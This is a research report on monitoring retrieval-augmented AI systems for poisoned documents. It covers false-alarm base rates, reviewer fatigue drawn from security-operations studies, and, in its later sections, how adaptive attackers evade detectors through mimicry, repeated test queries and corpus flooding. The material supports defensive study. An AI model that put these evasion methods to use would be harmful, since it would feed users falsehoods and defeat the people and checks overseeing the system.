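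Planting text doesn't always work. *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) describes a test in which researchers posted about invented topics on sites that AI search tools often cite. Four tools cited one made-up concept within a week, but most of the other topics never appeared. *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (AdNews, 2026) reports on a Reddit group with 46,000 followers that discusses ways to feed falsehoods to AI systems. Similar groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI summary to repeat a false report that Donald Trump had died.

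These cases show that people plant text and sometimes succeed, but they don't give a base rate. For closed corpora, such as a firm's policy files or old support tickets, there is no comparable set of public cases. That could mean such attacks are rare, companies keep them quiet, or nobody notices them.

### Wikipedia's vandalism bot

Wikipedia, which anyone can edit, offers a comparison with better numbers. Software has screened its incoming edits for vandalism for many years. *PAN Wikipedia Vandalism Corpus 2010 (PAN-WVC-10)* (2010), a collection for testing vandalism detectors, contains 32,452 edits. Paid annotators helped identify 2,391 of them as vandalism, a base rate of 7.4%.

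ClueBot NG is a Wikipedia bot that undoes edits it scores as vandalism. Its operators choose a false-positive rate, and that choice determines the share of vandalism it catches. The rate was 0.25% in a 2010 discussion of the bot's trial, on Wikipedia's *Bots/Requests for approval/ClueBot NG/Trial 2* page. One participant said people had generally accepted that rate because the bot removed so much vandalism. Another found it discouraging for a user to have an edit undone by a machine and then face an arduous appeal.

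English Wikipedia received almost 200,000 edits a day that autumn. If 7.4% were vandalism and the bot caught half of it (an assumed figure), it would undo about 7,400 bad edits and about 460 good ones a day, for a precision of 94%. If only one edit in 10,000 were bad, and the detection and false-positive rates stayed the same, it would undo ten bad edits and 500 good ones a day, for a precision of 2%.

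ClueBot NG could therefore tolerate a false-positive rate hundreds of times higher than the one Axelsson wanted, because vandalism is so common. Even at a 4% false-positive rate, about half of its reverts would have been correct, but the accepted limit was 0.25%. The bot reverts edits without human approval, and each mistake undoes a volunteer's work. A RAG filter that deletes passages automatically also does damage when it is wrong, but the author of a deleted passage is unlikely to find out and complain.

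The comparison is limited because much vandalism is crude, while an attacker writes a poisoned passage to look ordinary. ClueBot NG's 0.25% also suited a base rate of 7.4%, so it may not suit a RAG monitor with a different base rate.

Published error rates for such tools also need careful reading. A planning page on Wikimedia Phabricator, where Wikipedia's developers track their work, estimates a false-positive rate of about 1% for Automoderator, a newer tool that also undoes edits. The page approximates this rate by the share of the tool's reverts that another user later undoes. That share is one minus precision, whereas a false-positive rate is the share of clean edits wrongly flagged. If 7.4% of edits are vandalism and a tool catches half of it, a tool with 1% of its reverts wrong would flag only about 0.04% of clean edits. Reading the 1% as a share of clean edits would overstate the number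 of mistakes about 25 times.

### Three workloads

The estimates below are illustrative. The workloads, the amounts of poison, the 98% detection rate and the 1% false-positive rate are all assumptions, though RevPRAG's main result is about as good as those two rates. Both rates apply to whichever item the monitor checks.

The first workload is a single scan of a stored corpus of 2,681,468 passages, the same size as the one Mohanty and colleagues used, with five passages poisoned to change the answer to one question. In the second, a monitor checks 100,000 answers a day, of which ten are poisoned, a number between the five and 34 false answers estimated from the chatbot audits. In the third, a monitor screens 1,000 new documents a day, of which one is poisoned.

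| Workload | Real alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored corpus, one scan | 5 | 26,800 | 0.02% |
| Answers, per day | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| New documents, per day | 1 | 10 | 9% |

Reviewers of the corpus scan would have to check about 5,500 flagged passages for each poisoned one. If the attacker had targeted 100 questions, as in the PoisonedRAG experiments, the scan would produce 490 real alarms and the same 26,800 false ones, and precision would rise to 1.8%. The scan happens once, so the operator can spread the review over months, while the monitor on answers produces another 1,000 false alarms every day.

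The result for new documents looks manageable because it assumes one poisoned document a day. That is 365 a year, which seems far too many for a company's internal files. With one a year, the monitor would probably catch the poisoned document, but it would still raise about ten false alarms a day, or 3,650 a year, so precision would be 0.03%.

It also assumes that the monitor makes one decision per document. If the monitor instead checks each of a document's ten passages at a 1% false-positive rate, and the errors are independent, it will flag 9.6% of clean documents. False alarms rise from ten to about 96 a day, and precision falls from 9% to 1%.

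### From flagged passages to flagged questions

False alarms also accumulate at retrieval. If a system fetches ten passages per question and errors are independent, a monitor with a 1% false-positive rate per passage flags at least one passage for 9.6% of clean questions (1 − 0.99¹⁰). At the 10.3% rate that Kumar and Sahaym measured for DRS, that share rises to 66%.

Independence is a strong assumption, because passages retrieved for the same question share a subject and often a style, so a detector that misjudges one may well misjudge the others. If every false alarm came in a set where the detector flagged all ten passages, a 1% rate per passage would affect only 1% of questions. If no clean set contained more than one false alarm, it would affect 10%. The true figure lies between those limits, and independence puts it close to the upper one. For a rate of 10.3%, the limits are 10.3% and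 100%, so a measurement per passage leaves the workload very uncertain. An operator can measure the workload directly by counting flagged sets in a sample of ordinary questions.

### Measured rates in place of assumed ones

Few published detectors reach both a 1% false-positive rate and a 98% detection rate. The next table applies the average rates that Kumar and Sahaym measured over four corpora to the same workload of 100,000 answers a day. The assumptions are that the system retrieves ten passages for each answer, one flagged passage is enough to raise an alarm, and each of the ten poisoned answers depends on one poisoned passage. The table gives false alarms in two columns, one for errors that cluster in the same sets of retrieved passages and one for errors that are independent.

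| Detector | False-positive rate per passage | False alarms a day, errors together | False alarms a day, errors independent | Poisoned answers caught, of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 0.3% | 300 | 3,000 | 3.5 |
| Near-duplicate filter | 3.9% | 3,900 | 32,800 | 4.2 |
| RAGDefender | 5.7% | 5,700 | 44,400 | 8.8 |
| RAGuard | 9.8% | 9,800 | 64,300 | 9.0 |
| DRS | 10.3% | 10,300 | 66,300 | 2.0 |
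| TrustRAG, first stage | 24.4% | 24,400 | 93,900 | 10.0 |
| Contradiction check | 42.0% | 42,000 | 99,600 | 0.8 |

The perplexity filter has the highest precision, at 1.2% if its errors occur together and 0.1% if they are independent, but it misses about two thirds of the poison. RAGuard catches more than twice as much, but its precision is below 0.1% in both cases. TrustRAG catches almost all of it but flags at least 24% of all answers, so its alarms are almost no help in locating the poison.

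The perplexity filter doesn't lead on every corpus. It missed all the poison among Wikipedia passages, so an operator with that corpus would get at least 500 false alarms a day and no real ones.

The table probably overstates how well several of the other detectors work, too. TrustRAG, RAGDefender and the near-duplicate filter compare passages with one another, and in these tests they had five poisoned passages to find rather than one. RAGDefender's published rule for single-passage questions also removes at least one passage from every set, so on such questions it would raise an alarm for all 100,000 answers.

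Some detectors judge the whole answer or retrieved set, so their rates need no conversion. RevPRAG's false-positive rate ranged from 0.1% to 7.5% in different tests. If ten of 100,000 daily answers are poisoned and the detector catches 98% of them, those rates would produce 100 to 7,500 false alarms a day, with precision falling from 8.9% to 0.1%. The lowest rate gives the best result of any detector considered here for this workload. The Attention-Variance Filter removed a passage from 24% of clean sets on average, which would be 24,000 false alarms a day if someone reviewed each removal.

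For the gap monitor that Dahal and Xiong tested, the share of alarms that are real would depend heavily on the attack. With one poisoned passage per HotpotQA question, the monitor's rates were almost exactly those assumed above, so it would raise about 1,000 false alarms and ten real ones a day. With five poisoned passages per question, it stopped no attacks, so the overseer would still see about 1,000 alarms a day, but all of them would be false.

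### The false-positive rate an operator would need

The base rate is too uncertain for a single estimate of precision to be of much use. The table below covers base rates from one in ten to one in a million, again assuming a 98% detection rate. The last column gives the false-positive rate at which half the alarms would be real.

| Base rate | Precision at 1% false positives | Precision at 0.1% | Precision at 0.01% | False-positive rate for half of alarms to be real |
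|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 92% | 99% | 99.9% | 1 in 9 |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 91% | 99% | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.9% | 50% | 91% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% | 8.9% | 49% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 8.9% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Wikipedia vandalism belongs near the top of the table. Khodayari and colleagues found planted instructions on eight pages in a million, which puts them near the one-in-100,000 row. The planted instructions that promote something belong in the bottom row. Chatbot answers that repeat planted claims might be anywhere from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000, depending on how often people ask about such claims.

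Half of the alarms would be real if the false-positive rate were about one in 550,000 for the stored corpus, one in 10,200 for answers and one in 1,020 for new documents. A detector that catches less of the poison needs a lower rate. The perplexity filter caught 35% of the poison on average, so it would need a rate of about one in 29,000 for answers. Its measured false-positive rate of 0.3% per passage is 86 times too high, even if all its errors fall in the same sets.

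Requiring half of all alarms to be real is demanding, and some operators could accept less. If only one alarm in ten had to be real, the permitted false-positive rate would be nine times as high, or about 0.09% for answers and 0.9% for new documents. Screening new documents at a 1% false-positive rate would then come close to the limit, provided that one document in 1,000 is poisoned and the monitor raises at most one alarm per document.

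The published tests contain far too little clean material to show that a detector meets such targets. To be 95% confident that a false-positive rate is below one in 10,200, an operator would need to test about 31,000 clean answers without a false alarm.

Measuring the base rate is harder. An operator could draw answers at random and check each one against trusted sources. To rule out a base rate above one in 10,000 with the same confidence, the operator would have to check about 30,000 answers and find no poison, and the checkers would have to recognize well-written falsehoods. Counting confirmed alarms takes less work, but it includes only the poison that the detector can find. If a monitor confirms two poisoned answers a day, the true total may be two or 20, depending on a detection rate that the operator can't observe.

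The daily counts also treat every alarm as separate. If ten users ask the same question and get an answer based on the same poisoned passage, the ten real alarms are one incident, which reviewers need to find only once. False alarms also repeat when a popular question keeps retrieving a clean passage that the detector flags. Merging these duplicates would leave fewer alarms to review, but the share that are real could go up or down.

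Averages also hide the timing of attacks. An average of one poisoned document a day could mean an attacker uploads 365 on a single day and none for the rest of the year. On that day, the monitor would raise about 358 real alarms and ten false ones. On each of the other 364 days, it would raise about ten alarms, all false. Precision over the year would still be 9%.

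## What do many false alarms do to the people who check them?

Large organizations employ analysts in security operations centers (SOCs) to check alarms that are mostly false. These teams watch the organization's computers and networks, often around the clock, and decide which alerts need action. Researchers have interviewed the analysts, counted their alerts and tested their judgment, and psychologists have studied how well people find things that rarely appear. These studies are the best available guide to how an overseer would cope with a poisoning detector's false alarms.

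Many analysts complain of alert fatigue, the loss of attention and care that follows from handling many false alarms. Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette (2025), in *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)*, attribute this fatigue to the overwhelming number of benign alerts. They think the problem is worse at firms that monitor other companies' networks, because analysts there switch between customers and know less about each business. It is harder to establish how often fatigue causes analysts to miss attacks.

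### What analysts mean by a false positive

For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 SOC staff and then interviewed 21 from seven SOCs. In the survey, 14 people agreed that their tools frequently raise false positives, and two disagreed. Twelve found the number of alerts from intrusion detectors overwhelming, and four did not. Estimates of how many alerts were real varied widely, with one respondent saying one in every 100 investigated and another saying 50 in every 200.

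The 99% in the title is one lead analyst's estimate of the share of alarms that are false, and the tools' false-positive rate could be far lower. The analyst added that the team still had to look at every alarm.

When the interviewers asked what counted as a false positive, analysts distinguished false alarms from what one of them called benign triggers. In a false alarm, the tool reacts although nothing relevant to security has happened. One customer sells furniture called a drop table, and each sale sets off an alarm because "drop table" is also a command for deleting part of a database. In a benign trigger, the tool correctly detects what it was designed to detect, but the organization has a legitimate reason for allowing it. For example, a rule that detects outdated versions of Java constantly sets off alarms at companies that have chosen to keep running them.

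Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that benign triggers accounted for most of the 99%. This may explain why the SOC staff interviewed for *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019) worried about the volume of alerts but did not see false positives as a major problem. An analyst who counts benign triggers as correct alarms can have far too many alerts and still report few false positives.

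Retrieval corpora would produce benign triggers too. A near-duplicate filter that flags copies of one press release is working as designed, so measuring similarity more accurately wouldn't prevent the alarm. The reviewer still has to find out why the passages are alike.

The interviews cover a narrow group. Most participants worked in the UK, mainly for security companies, and the researchers recruited them through existing contacts.

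### Four years of alerts at one center

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues report measured rates from the nine-member SOC at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. They collected 115.6 million alerts that one monitoring tool had raised between 2018 and 2022 and compared them with the SOC's own reports on successful attacks. The table covers the last 578 days of data.

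| Cause of alert | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack attempt | 3,948,645 | 27% |
| Benign trigger | 7,057,012 | 49% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 24% |

Only one alert in about 13,000 came from a successful attack, a precision of about 0.01%. If alerts about failed attempts also count as correct, precision rises to at least 27%. An operator of a RAG system would likewise have to decide whether an alert counts as correct when a detector finds a poisoned passage that no user's question has ever retrieved.

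The 1,114 alerts also came from very few incidents. In November 2021, an attacker broke into a server through a database account with no password, and the activity that followed set off 1,101 alerts. If the table includes all of them, this one break-in accounts for 99% of the alerts from successful attacks. The first alert arrived at 3:44 a.m., two minutes after the attacker connected, and an analyst recognized the incident and cut off the server at 7:11. Across the SOC's reports, analysts discovered attacks most often between 8 and 10 a.m., when more analysts were at work.

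Fewer alerts wouldn't have exposed every attack, because the network alerts could not have revealed four of the 11 successful attacks that Yang and colleagues matched against them. The center lets outside researchers connect from anywhere, so it probably gets more harmless and failed connections than a typical company does.

Software automatically blocked 45% of the alerts in the later period. That left 13,764 a day, or about 1,500 for each of the nine team members if all worked every day. Nobody can examine that many carefully, so some will get little or no attention. Cybersecurity Insiders' *Restoring SOC Team Confidence Amid Waves of False Positives* (2025) reports that teams ignore 62% of alerts because they lack the capacity to handle them, and that 71% of respondents fear missing a real attack. Both figures come from a 2024 survey by Vectra AI, which sells detection software and benefits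 if people think existing tools are failing.

### How false alarms affect judgment

In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, Layman and Roden (2023) tested whether people judge alarms less accurately when most of them are false, which interviews and alert counts can't show. They recruited 51 volunteers at a US university. Each participant played a junior analyst and judged 50 alarms about accounts that had logged in from two distant cities within an implausibly short time. They could escalate an alarm to a senior analyst or dismiss it. Half the alarms were false in one group and 86% in the other, and no participant knew which group they were in. The table shows group averages.

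| | 50% of alarms false | 86% of alarms false |
|---|---|---|
| Real alarms escalated | 78% | 69% |
| Escalated alarms that were real | 80% | 42% |
| Decisions that were correct | 75% | 76% |
| Time per alarm | 15.6 seconds | 21.4 seconds |

The fall in precision from 80% to 42% is mostly the base-rate effect again, rather than worse judgment. People in both groups might have escalated 78% of the real alarms and 20% of the false ones. The first group saw 25 of each, so at those rates a typical participant would escalate 19.5 real alarms and five false ones, for a precision of 80%. The second group saw seven real alarms and 43 false ones, so a typical participant would escalate 5.5 real alarms and 8.6 false ones, for a precision of 39%.

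The effect on time is clearer, with participants in the second group taking 37% longer per alarm. One of them described escalating many doubtful alarms "so that a threat would not go unnoticed."

The two groups did not differ significantly in the share of real alarms they escalated. But each person in the second group saw only seven real alarms, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate decline. The groups also did not differ significantly in the workload and frustration they reported on a questionnaire. Each session lasted only about an hour, however, so these results are little evidence about fatigue or other effects that months of such work could have.

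Analysts who correctly judge an alarm to be false cannot always explain why. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, gave 12 analysts six cases from their own security operations center (SOC), with their usual tools and 30 minutes for all six. The analysts judged 60 of the 72 cases correctly but gave a sound explanation for only 22. In one case, a firewall rule allowed unusual traffic from software developers. Eleven analysts recognized the alarm as false, but only one could explain why.

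The accuracy figure is somewhat uncertain because the paper lists one case as a false alarm in its summary of cases but as a true alarm in a footnote. If the footnote is right, the analysts judged 54 cases correctly, or 75%.

Explanations matter because an analyst who relies on what feels normal may dismiss an attack that also feels normal. Kersten, Beelen and colleagues (2025), in *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert Investigation Process*, watched five junior analysts carry out 400 investigations while thinking aloud. The analysts often relied on assumptions without considering all the relevant evidence. Successful attacks were so rare at that security operations center that the researchers had to insert ten of their own, which made 11% of the alerts real. The study is therefore better evidence of how analysts investigate than of how alert they stay when almost every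 alert is false.

### Missing what is rare

People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures resembling X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. People who rarely find anything tend to stop searching sooner, and they want stronger evidence before reporting a target.

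Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms showing cancer and 50 without cancer into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

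Some of these misses may be hasty responses. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff (2007) found that the effect largely disappeared in a similar search task when people could correct their previous answer, although it persisted in later experiments with harder searches. Being able to correct mistakes also helps only if people do it. Layman and Roden let participants return to any earlier alarm, but only four people went back to change an answer, and they revised ten alarms in total.

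Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, looked for the effect in email security. Participants handled 300 emails in a simulated office job, and attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the messages. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate, and accuracy fell logarithmically as attacks became rarer. But at 1%, each participant received only three attacks, so missing one changed that person's miss rate by 33 percentage points. Sawyer and Hancock also raise the possibility of deliberately making an opponent more prone to miss rare attacks.

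Layman and Roden found no clear loss of detection when they compared 50% and 86% harmless items. They point out that Sawyer and Hancock saw a loss only when 99% of the items were harmless, which could explain the difference. Many of the workloads estimated for RAG systems fall in the range where the loss appeared. For example, if a reviewer gets 1,000 false alarms and ten real ones a day, about 99% of the alarms are false.

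A reviewer therefore acts as a second detector, with their own detection and false-positive rates. Suppose the software flags 9.8 of ten poisoned answers and reviewers miss 30% of those, as in the 2005 experiment. Reviewers would then confirm about 6.9 of the ten. If they also mistook 20% of the 1,000 false alarms for poison, they would wrongly confirm 200 clean answers, and only 3.3% of their confirmed cases would be real.

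That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because it combines the worst result of one experiment with the worst of another. People who have grown used to dismissing alarms miss more real ones but also confirm fewer false ones. Professionals may also do better. In the study by Moosmann and colleagues, analysts wrongly called a false alarm real in five of 48 judgments, counting the disputed case as a false alarm. At that rate, they would still wrongly confirm about 100 of the 1,000.

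### An alert left for 58 hours

Capita, a British outsourcing company that administers pensions among other services, suffered a major breach in March 2023 after its security software correctly raised an alarm. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), fined Capita £14 million. The ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025) gives a detailed timeline.

At 7:52 a.m. on March 22, an employee's computer downloaded a malicious file. Within ten minutes, the software had raised an alert at the second-highest priority level that identified the device in plain English. Capita aimed to respond to 95% of such alerts within an hour. By 12:21 p.m., the attacker was using an administrator's account with wide access to the network. Capita's security operations center isolated the computer 58 hours after the alert, too late to keep the attacker out. The attacker later copied data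 on about 6.7 million people and deployed ransomware. The regulator concluded that a response within an hour would probably have confined the attack to a single device.

The regulator, the ICO, did not accept Capita's explanation that its SOC had been handling far more alerts than normal. High-priority alerts had doubled compared with the average, and alerts overall had risen by 22%. But the SOC had met its one-hour target for fewer than 30% of high-priority alerts in every month since November 2022, and it did slightly worse in December and January, when there were fewer alerts, than in March. No highest-priority alert was open at the time to draw staff away.

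The SOC often had just one analyst per shift. The ICO cites industry guidance that a center handling about 200 alerts a day needs three to five. It suggests that the underlying problems were inadequate staffing, insufficient training and inefficient processes.

Fatigue may have contributed, but the ICO's findings on the alert don't establish that it did. The ICO removed the daily alert counts from the public version, so outsiders can't work out each analyst's load. A log also doesn't show whether an alert waited because the only analyst was busy or because the analyst no longer trusted the system.

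Alahmadi and colleagues report that during the 2013 breach at Target, an American retailer, a security operations center in Bangalore passed a malware alarm to one in Minneapolis, which took no action. They suggest that the security team might have been skeptical of the alarm, but this is conjecture because they did not interview the team.

### A thousand alarms in staff hours

A monitor that wrongly flags 1% of 100,000 daily answers produces about 1,000 alarms a day. The table converts that number into working time using review times from the studies above. The last row is calculated from the guidance the ICO cites, assuming three eight-hour shifts a day and staffing proportional to the number of alerts.

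| Basis | Time per alarm | Hours for 1,000 alarms | Eight-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers, half of alarms false | 15.6 seconds | 4.3 | 0.5 |
| Volunteers, 86% of alarms false | 21.4 seconds | 5.9 | 0.7 |
| Professional analysts, time allowed per case | 5 minutes | 83 | 10 |
| Industry staffing guidance | 22–36 minutes | 360–600 | 45–75 |

The estimates differ by a factor of more than 100, mainly because the tasks differ. The volunteers had a small table of details for each alarm and a playbook with typical travel times and rules for judging it. They only had to decide whether someone else should investigate, so their times leave out the investigation. The professionals had to search several systems and write an explanation, and 11 of the 12 used the full half hour. The estimate in the last row overstates the time spent on each alarm because those staff also have other duties.

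Five minutes seems a reasonable lower estimate for resolving an alarm. At that speed, 1,000 alarms a day would occupy ten people every day of the week. With five-day weeks, the operator would need about 15 employees before allowing for vacations or illness. If ten of the alarms were real and the reviewers recognized all of them, finding each poisoned answer would take more than eight hours of work.

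### Checking a claim

A suspect passage may take longer to judge than a network alert. An analyst who sees an unexpected scan can look up the computer in the organization's records and find that it runs a scheduled security test. In the study by Moosmann and colleagues, all 12 analysts judged a case like this correctly. A reviewer who reads that a company has replaced its chief executive has to check whether that is true. The reviewer may find the answer in a reliable outside source, but perhaps only the document's owner can confirm an internal price list or an unpublished policy.

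The reviewer can't safely check a claim against the rest of the corpus, since an attacker may have planted several passages that agree. Sources outside the corpus can conflict or be out of date. Even after finding that a passage is false, the reviewer may not know whether it is an attack or an ordinary mistake. An operator who only wants correct answers can remove the passage either way, but one looking for an intruder also has to find out who added it and why.

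Some passages would be quick to judge. A hidden instruction telling a model what to answer is recognizable on sight, and upload records may show that an unusual document came from a trusted employee. The two reviewers who sorted web pages for Khodayari and colleagues were looking for planted instructions, so they did not have to check whether each page's claims were true.

Analysts told Alahmadi and colleagues that they lost trust in tools that raised alarms without a usable explanation. A reviewer who sees only an embedding's distance from the average knows that the passage is unusual but not which sentence to doubt. In earlier experiments that Layman and Roden cite, people who couldn't verify individual alarms tended either to act on all of them or to ignore all of them. Reviewers of a RAG system who did the same could delete many clean passages or leave the poison in place.

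Assuming that checking one claim takes 20 minutes, 1,000 alarms a day would take 333 hours to check, or about 42 eight-hour shifts. No published study appears to have measured how long human reviewers take to check flagged passages from a poisoned corpus, or how many they judge correctly.

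## What can an attacker who knows the detector do?

Most of the detection rates given so far come from attacks that weren't designed to evade the detector. An adaptive attacker knows how the detector works and changes the attack to get past it. In two tests researchers ran on their own defenses, adaptive attackers got all or nearly all of their poisoned documents past the check. In a third test, they succeeded on about a fifth of the questions, using roughly a thousand times as much computing time as an ordinary attack.

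### Knowledge and access

An attacker may know only a detector's general method, or also its threshold, or even the internal activity of the model it monitors. Security researchers usually assume that attackers know the method, since developers publish designs and secrets leak. Kumar and Sahaym assume the attacker knows the algorithm, the thresholds and the rules for trusting sources. Mohanty and colleagues tested a weaker attacker, who has read how one check works but can't see the retriever or the language models. Choudhary and colleagues tested a far stronger attacker, who knows the model's internals and the exact clean passages that will appear beside the poison.

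All of these attackers can add text to the corpus, and none can alter the models. Kumar and Sahaym also allow the attacker to use several identities, to write anything in a document (including claims about its origin), and to ask questions as an ordinary user. The answers can reveal whether a document got past the detector. Keeping the threshold secret therefore gives only limited protection, since an attacker can learn by trial which documents pass.

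An attacker may want to get a false answer to users, and may also want to avoid raising an alarm that points to the document or its source. Another possible aim is to trigger alarms deliberately, to get honest documents blocked or use up the reviewers' time.

### Earlier failures

Attackers have adapted to detectors in other fields for decades. In *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, Wagner and Soto evaded a published anomaly detector by making an attack imitate normal behavior. When a detector keeps learning from new data, an attacker who supplies some of that data can shift what it treats as normal. In machine learning, researchers have repeatedly broken defenses that passed fixed tests, including ten detection methods in one study that Mohanty and colleagues cite.

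Many RAG defenses have not been tested adequately against attackers who adapt to them. *Protection Is Not One Event* covers 118 papers on protecting RAG systems against poisoning, data leaks and other threats, and 108 of them report that their defense helped. The survey's reviewers found the testing against adaptive attacks largely adequate in only 48. Just 11 tested an attacker who could send several queries and adjust them based on the system's replies. Papers on poisoning and similar manipulation did somewhat better, and about half tested adaptive attacks adequately. In one study the survey cites, an attack with access to the retriever's parameters raised a document detector's miss rate to about 96%.

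The survey also found that researchers almost always evaluate their own defenses. This gives them a reason to choose attacks that their defense can stop, so the results below are more credible when they are unfavorable to the defense.

### Three layers that failed together

Mohanty and colleagues' defense, TriShieldRAG, checks for poison at three points. An intake check scores each document and blocks it if the score is 0.5 or higher. At retrieval, a second layer ranks the passages by trust, based on their source, similarity to the question and how well their wording agrees with the other retrieved passages. Three language models from different companies then answer the question and vote. If they disagree, the system drops the least trusted passage and retrieves once more.

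The fixed attack in the table below uses the original PoisonedRAG passages, five for each of 100 questions. The adaptive attack uses the same false text, but the attacker has read how the intake check works. Each cell gives the attack success rate, averaged over three or four trials.

| Question set | Fixed attack, no defense | Fixed attack, TriShieldRAG | Adaptive attack, no defense | Adaptive attack, TriShieldRAG |
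|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 79% | 1% | 56% | 62% |
| HotpotQA | 89% | 10% | 86% | 85% |

The intake check accounts for nearly all of the success against the fixed attack. It blocked the poison for 99 of the 100 Natural Questions targets, but every poisoned document scored exactly 0.5, the minimum for blocking, and that score came entirely from one indicator. All 500 adaptive documents passed, with scores from 0.10 to 0.31, and the check also failed completely on the other corpora. Adapting took almost no effort, because the attacker needed no new false text, no queries to a model and no access to the retriever.

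Evading the detector weakened the attack. Without any defense, the adaptive version succeeded on 56% of the Natural Questions targets, compared with 79% for the original. An attacker who expected no detector would therefore do better with the original, but adapting would raise the success rate by 61 percentage points against TriShieldRAG. On HotpotQA, evasion lowered the success rate by only three points.

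The other two layers also failed to catch what the intake check missed, because both relied on the retrieved set as a whole, which the attacker had largely filled. The trust ranking favors passages whose wording agrees with the rest of the set. Poisoned passages that all push the same claim share more wording than independently written clean ones, so they can rank higher even when they are in the minority. Mohanty and colleagues had expected this reversal when poison reached half of the retrieved set, but they measured it at 21% on Natural Questions (about one passage in a set of five), 25% on HotpotQA and 56% on MS MARCO.

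The vote has a similar weakness. The three models come from different companies and learned from different data, but they all read the same passages. To measure the effect, Mohanty and colleagues bypassed the intake check and tested sets of five passages containing zero to five poisoned ones. Agreement ranges from 0 to 1.

| Poisoned passages, of five | Attack success rate | Agreement among the models | Questions where the system dropped a clean passage, of 100 |
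|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.94 | 11 |
| 1 | 13% | 0.92 | 6 |
| 2 | 42% | 0.90 | 1 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.84 | 0 |
| 4 | 81% | 0.84 | 0 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.96 | 0 |

The models agreed most when every passage was poisoned and almost every answer was wrong. A monitor that treated disagreement as a warning would have been least likely to raise an alarm in this worst case. It would also have raised false alarms, because the models sometimes phrased the same correct fact differently. In 11 of the 100 clean cases, these differences in wording led the system to drop a good passage.

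The reason TriShieldRAG did worse than no defense on Natural Questions is less clear. Mohanty and colleagues think the second retrieval discarded clean passages after the trust ranking had reversed. But in the controlled test above, the system dropped a clean passage for at most one question in 100 once two or more passages were poisoned. The increase in attack success also didn't recur on HotpotQA. The results are good evidence that TriShieldRAG gave no protection against this attacker, but they only weakly support the broader claim that layered defenses make attacks more successful.

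The intake check was supposed to include a third component that measured how far a document's embedding lay from the center of the corpus, but the released software never computed that center, so the component scored every document as zero. The results therefore don't show whether an embedding detector would have caught some of the 500 documents or failed as well.

### Learning from what gets through

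Kumar and Sahaym let their attacker see whether the detector had passed or blocked a document, which TriShieldRAG's attacker could not. The detector was their own trained scorer, tested on Natural Questions. The attacker could query it up to 500 times per document and used a small, freely available encoder to check that the document would still be retrieved. The scorer missed 3.0% of the poison before the attacker adapted and 97.7% afterward.

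The 97.7% is a miss rate, not an attack success rate. For the attack to succeed, the retriever must also fetch the document and the model must base its answer on it. The number of queries would be another obstacle in some systems. Each query tests a new version of the document, so an attacker without a copy of the detector would have to change the corpus hundreds of times and ask a question after each change. Those changes would be conspicuous on Wikipedia, but much less so on a website that the attacker owns and an operator re-indexes automatically. An attacker with a copy can test every version privately.

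The same documents also got past other detectors that the attacker had never queried. Kumar and Sahaym found miss rates from 6.9% to 100%, and the 6.9% came from a detector that also blocked almost every clean passage. An attacker who adapted to each detector in turn could achieve at least these miss rates.

Even without feedback, an attacker could evade the scorer with poison that closely imitated the corpus's own text. On Natural Questions, the retriever fetched 86% of these passages for their targets, and the scorer missed 95% of those fetched, so about 82% of the planted passages would have reached the model. For medical abstracts, 96% would have reached it, and for legal contracts, 38%. Imitation lowered the retrieval rate more in the legal corpus, and the scorer still caught half of the passages that were retrieved. Wagner and Soto described the same weakness in intrusion detection,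 and its size evidently depends on the corpus.

Kumar and Sahaym acknowledge that these results are mainly evidence against this particular scorer. Other detectors may not fail as badly, but the results show that an operator can't assume a 3% miss rate from a fixed test will hold once an attacker has tried to evade the detector.

One defense did hold up, though it detected little poisoning. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) tested 150 questions about UK building rules, with hypotheses fixed before any attacks were run. Ordinary poisoning succeeded on 33 of the 150, and an attacker who adapted to the defense did no better. But every version of the defense that checked answers against their sources worked by refusing to answer 69 to 80% of the poisoned questions, and this lowered accuracy on clean questions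 by up to 74 percentage points. In the main experiment, the check never found that a source contradicted an answer, only that the source didn't confirm it.

Another layer in the same thesis excluded every document that wasn't on an approved list, whatever the document contained. It caused no measurable loss of accuracy in the version tested, but it controls who can add text and doesn't detect poison. The system also summarized the corpus as a network of linked concepts, and text from unapproved documents could still reach the model through those summaries.

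### The argument that effective poison can't hide

Choudhary and colleagues make the strongest case that adaptive attackers face a limit. Suppose the system retrieves nine clean passages that support the right answer and one poisoned passage. If the poisoned passage changes the model's answer from right to wrong, it must have outweighed the other nine, and so influenced the answer far more than a typical clean passage does. The attacker can change the passage's wording, length and style, but the attack fails without that influence. A monitor that tracks influence would therefore measure something every successful attack needs.

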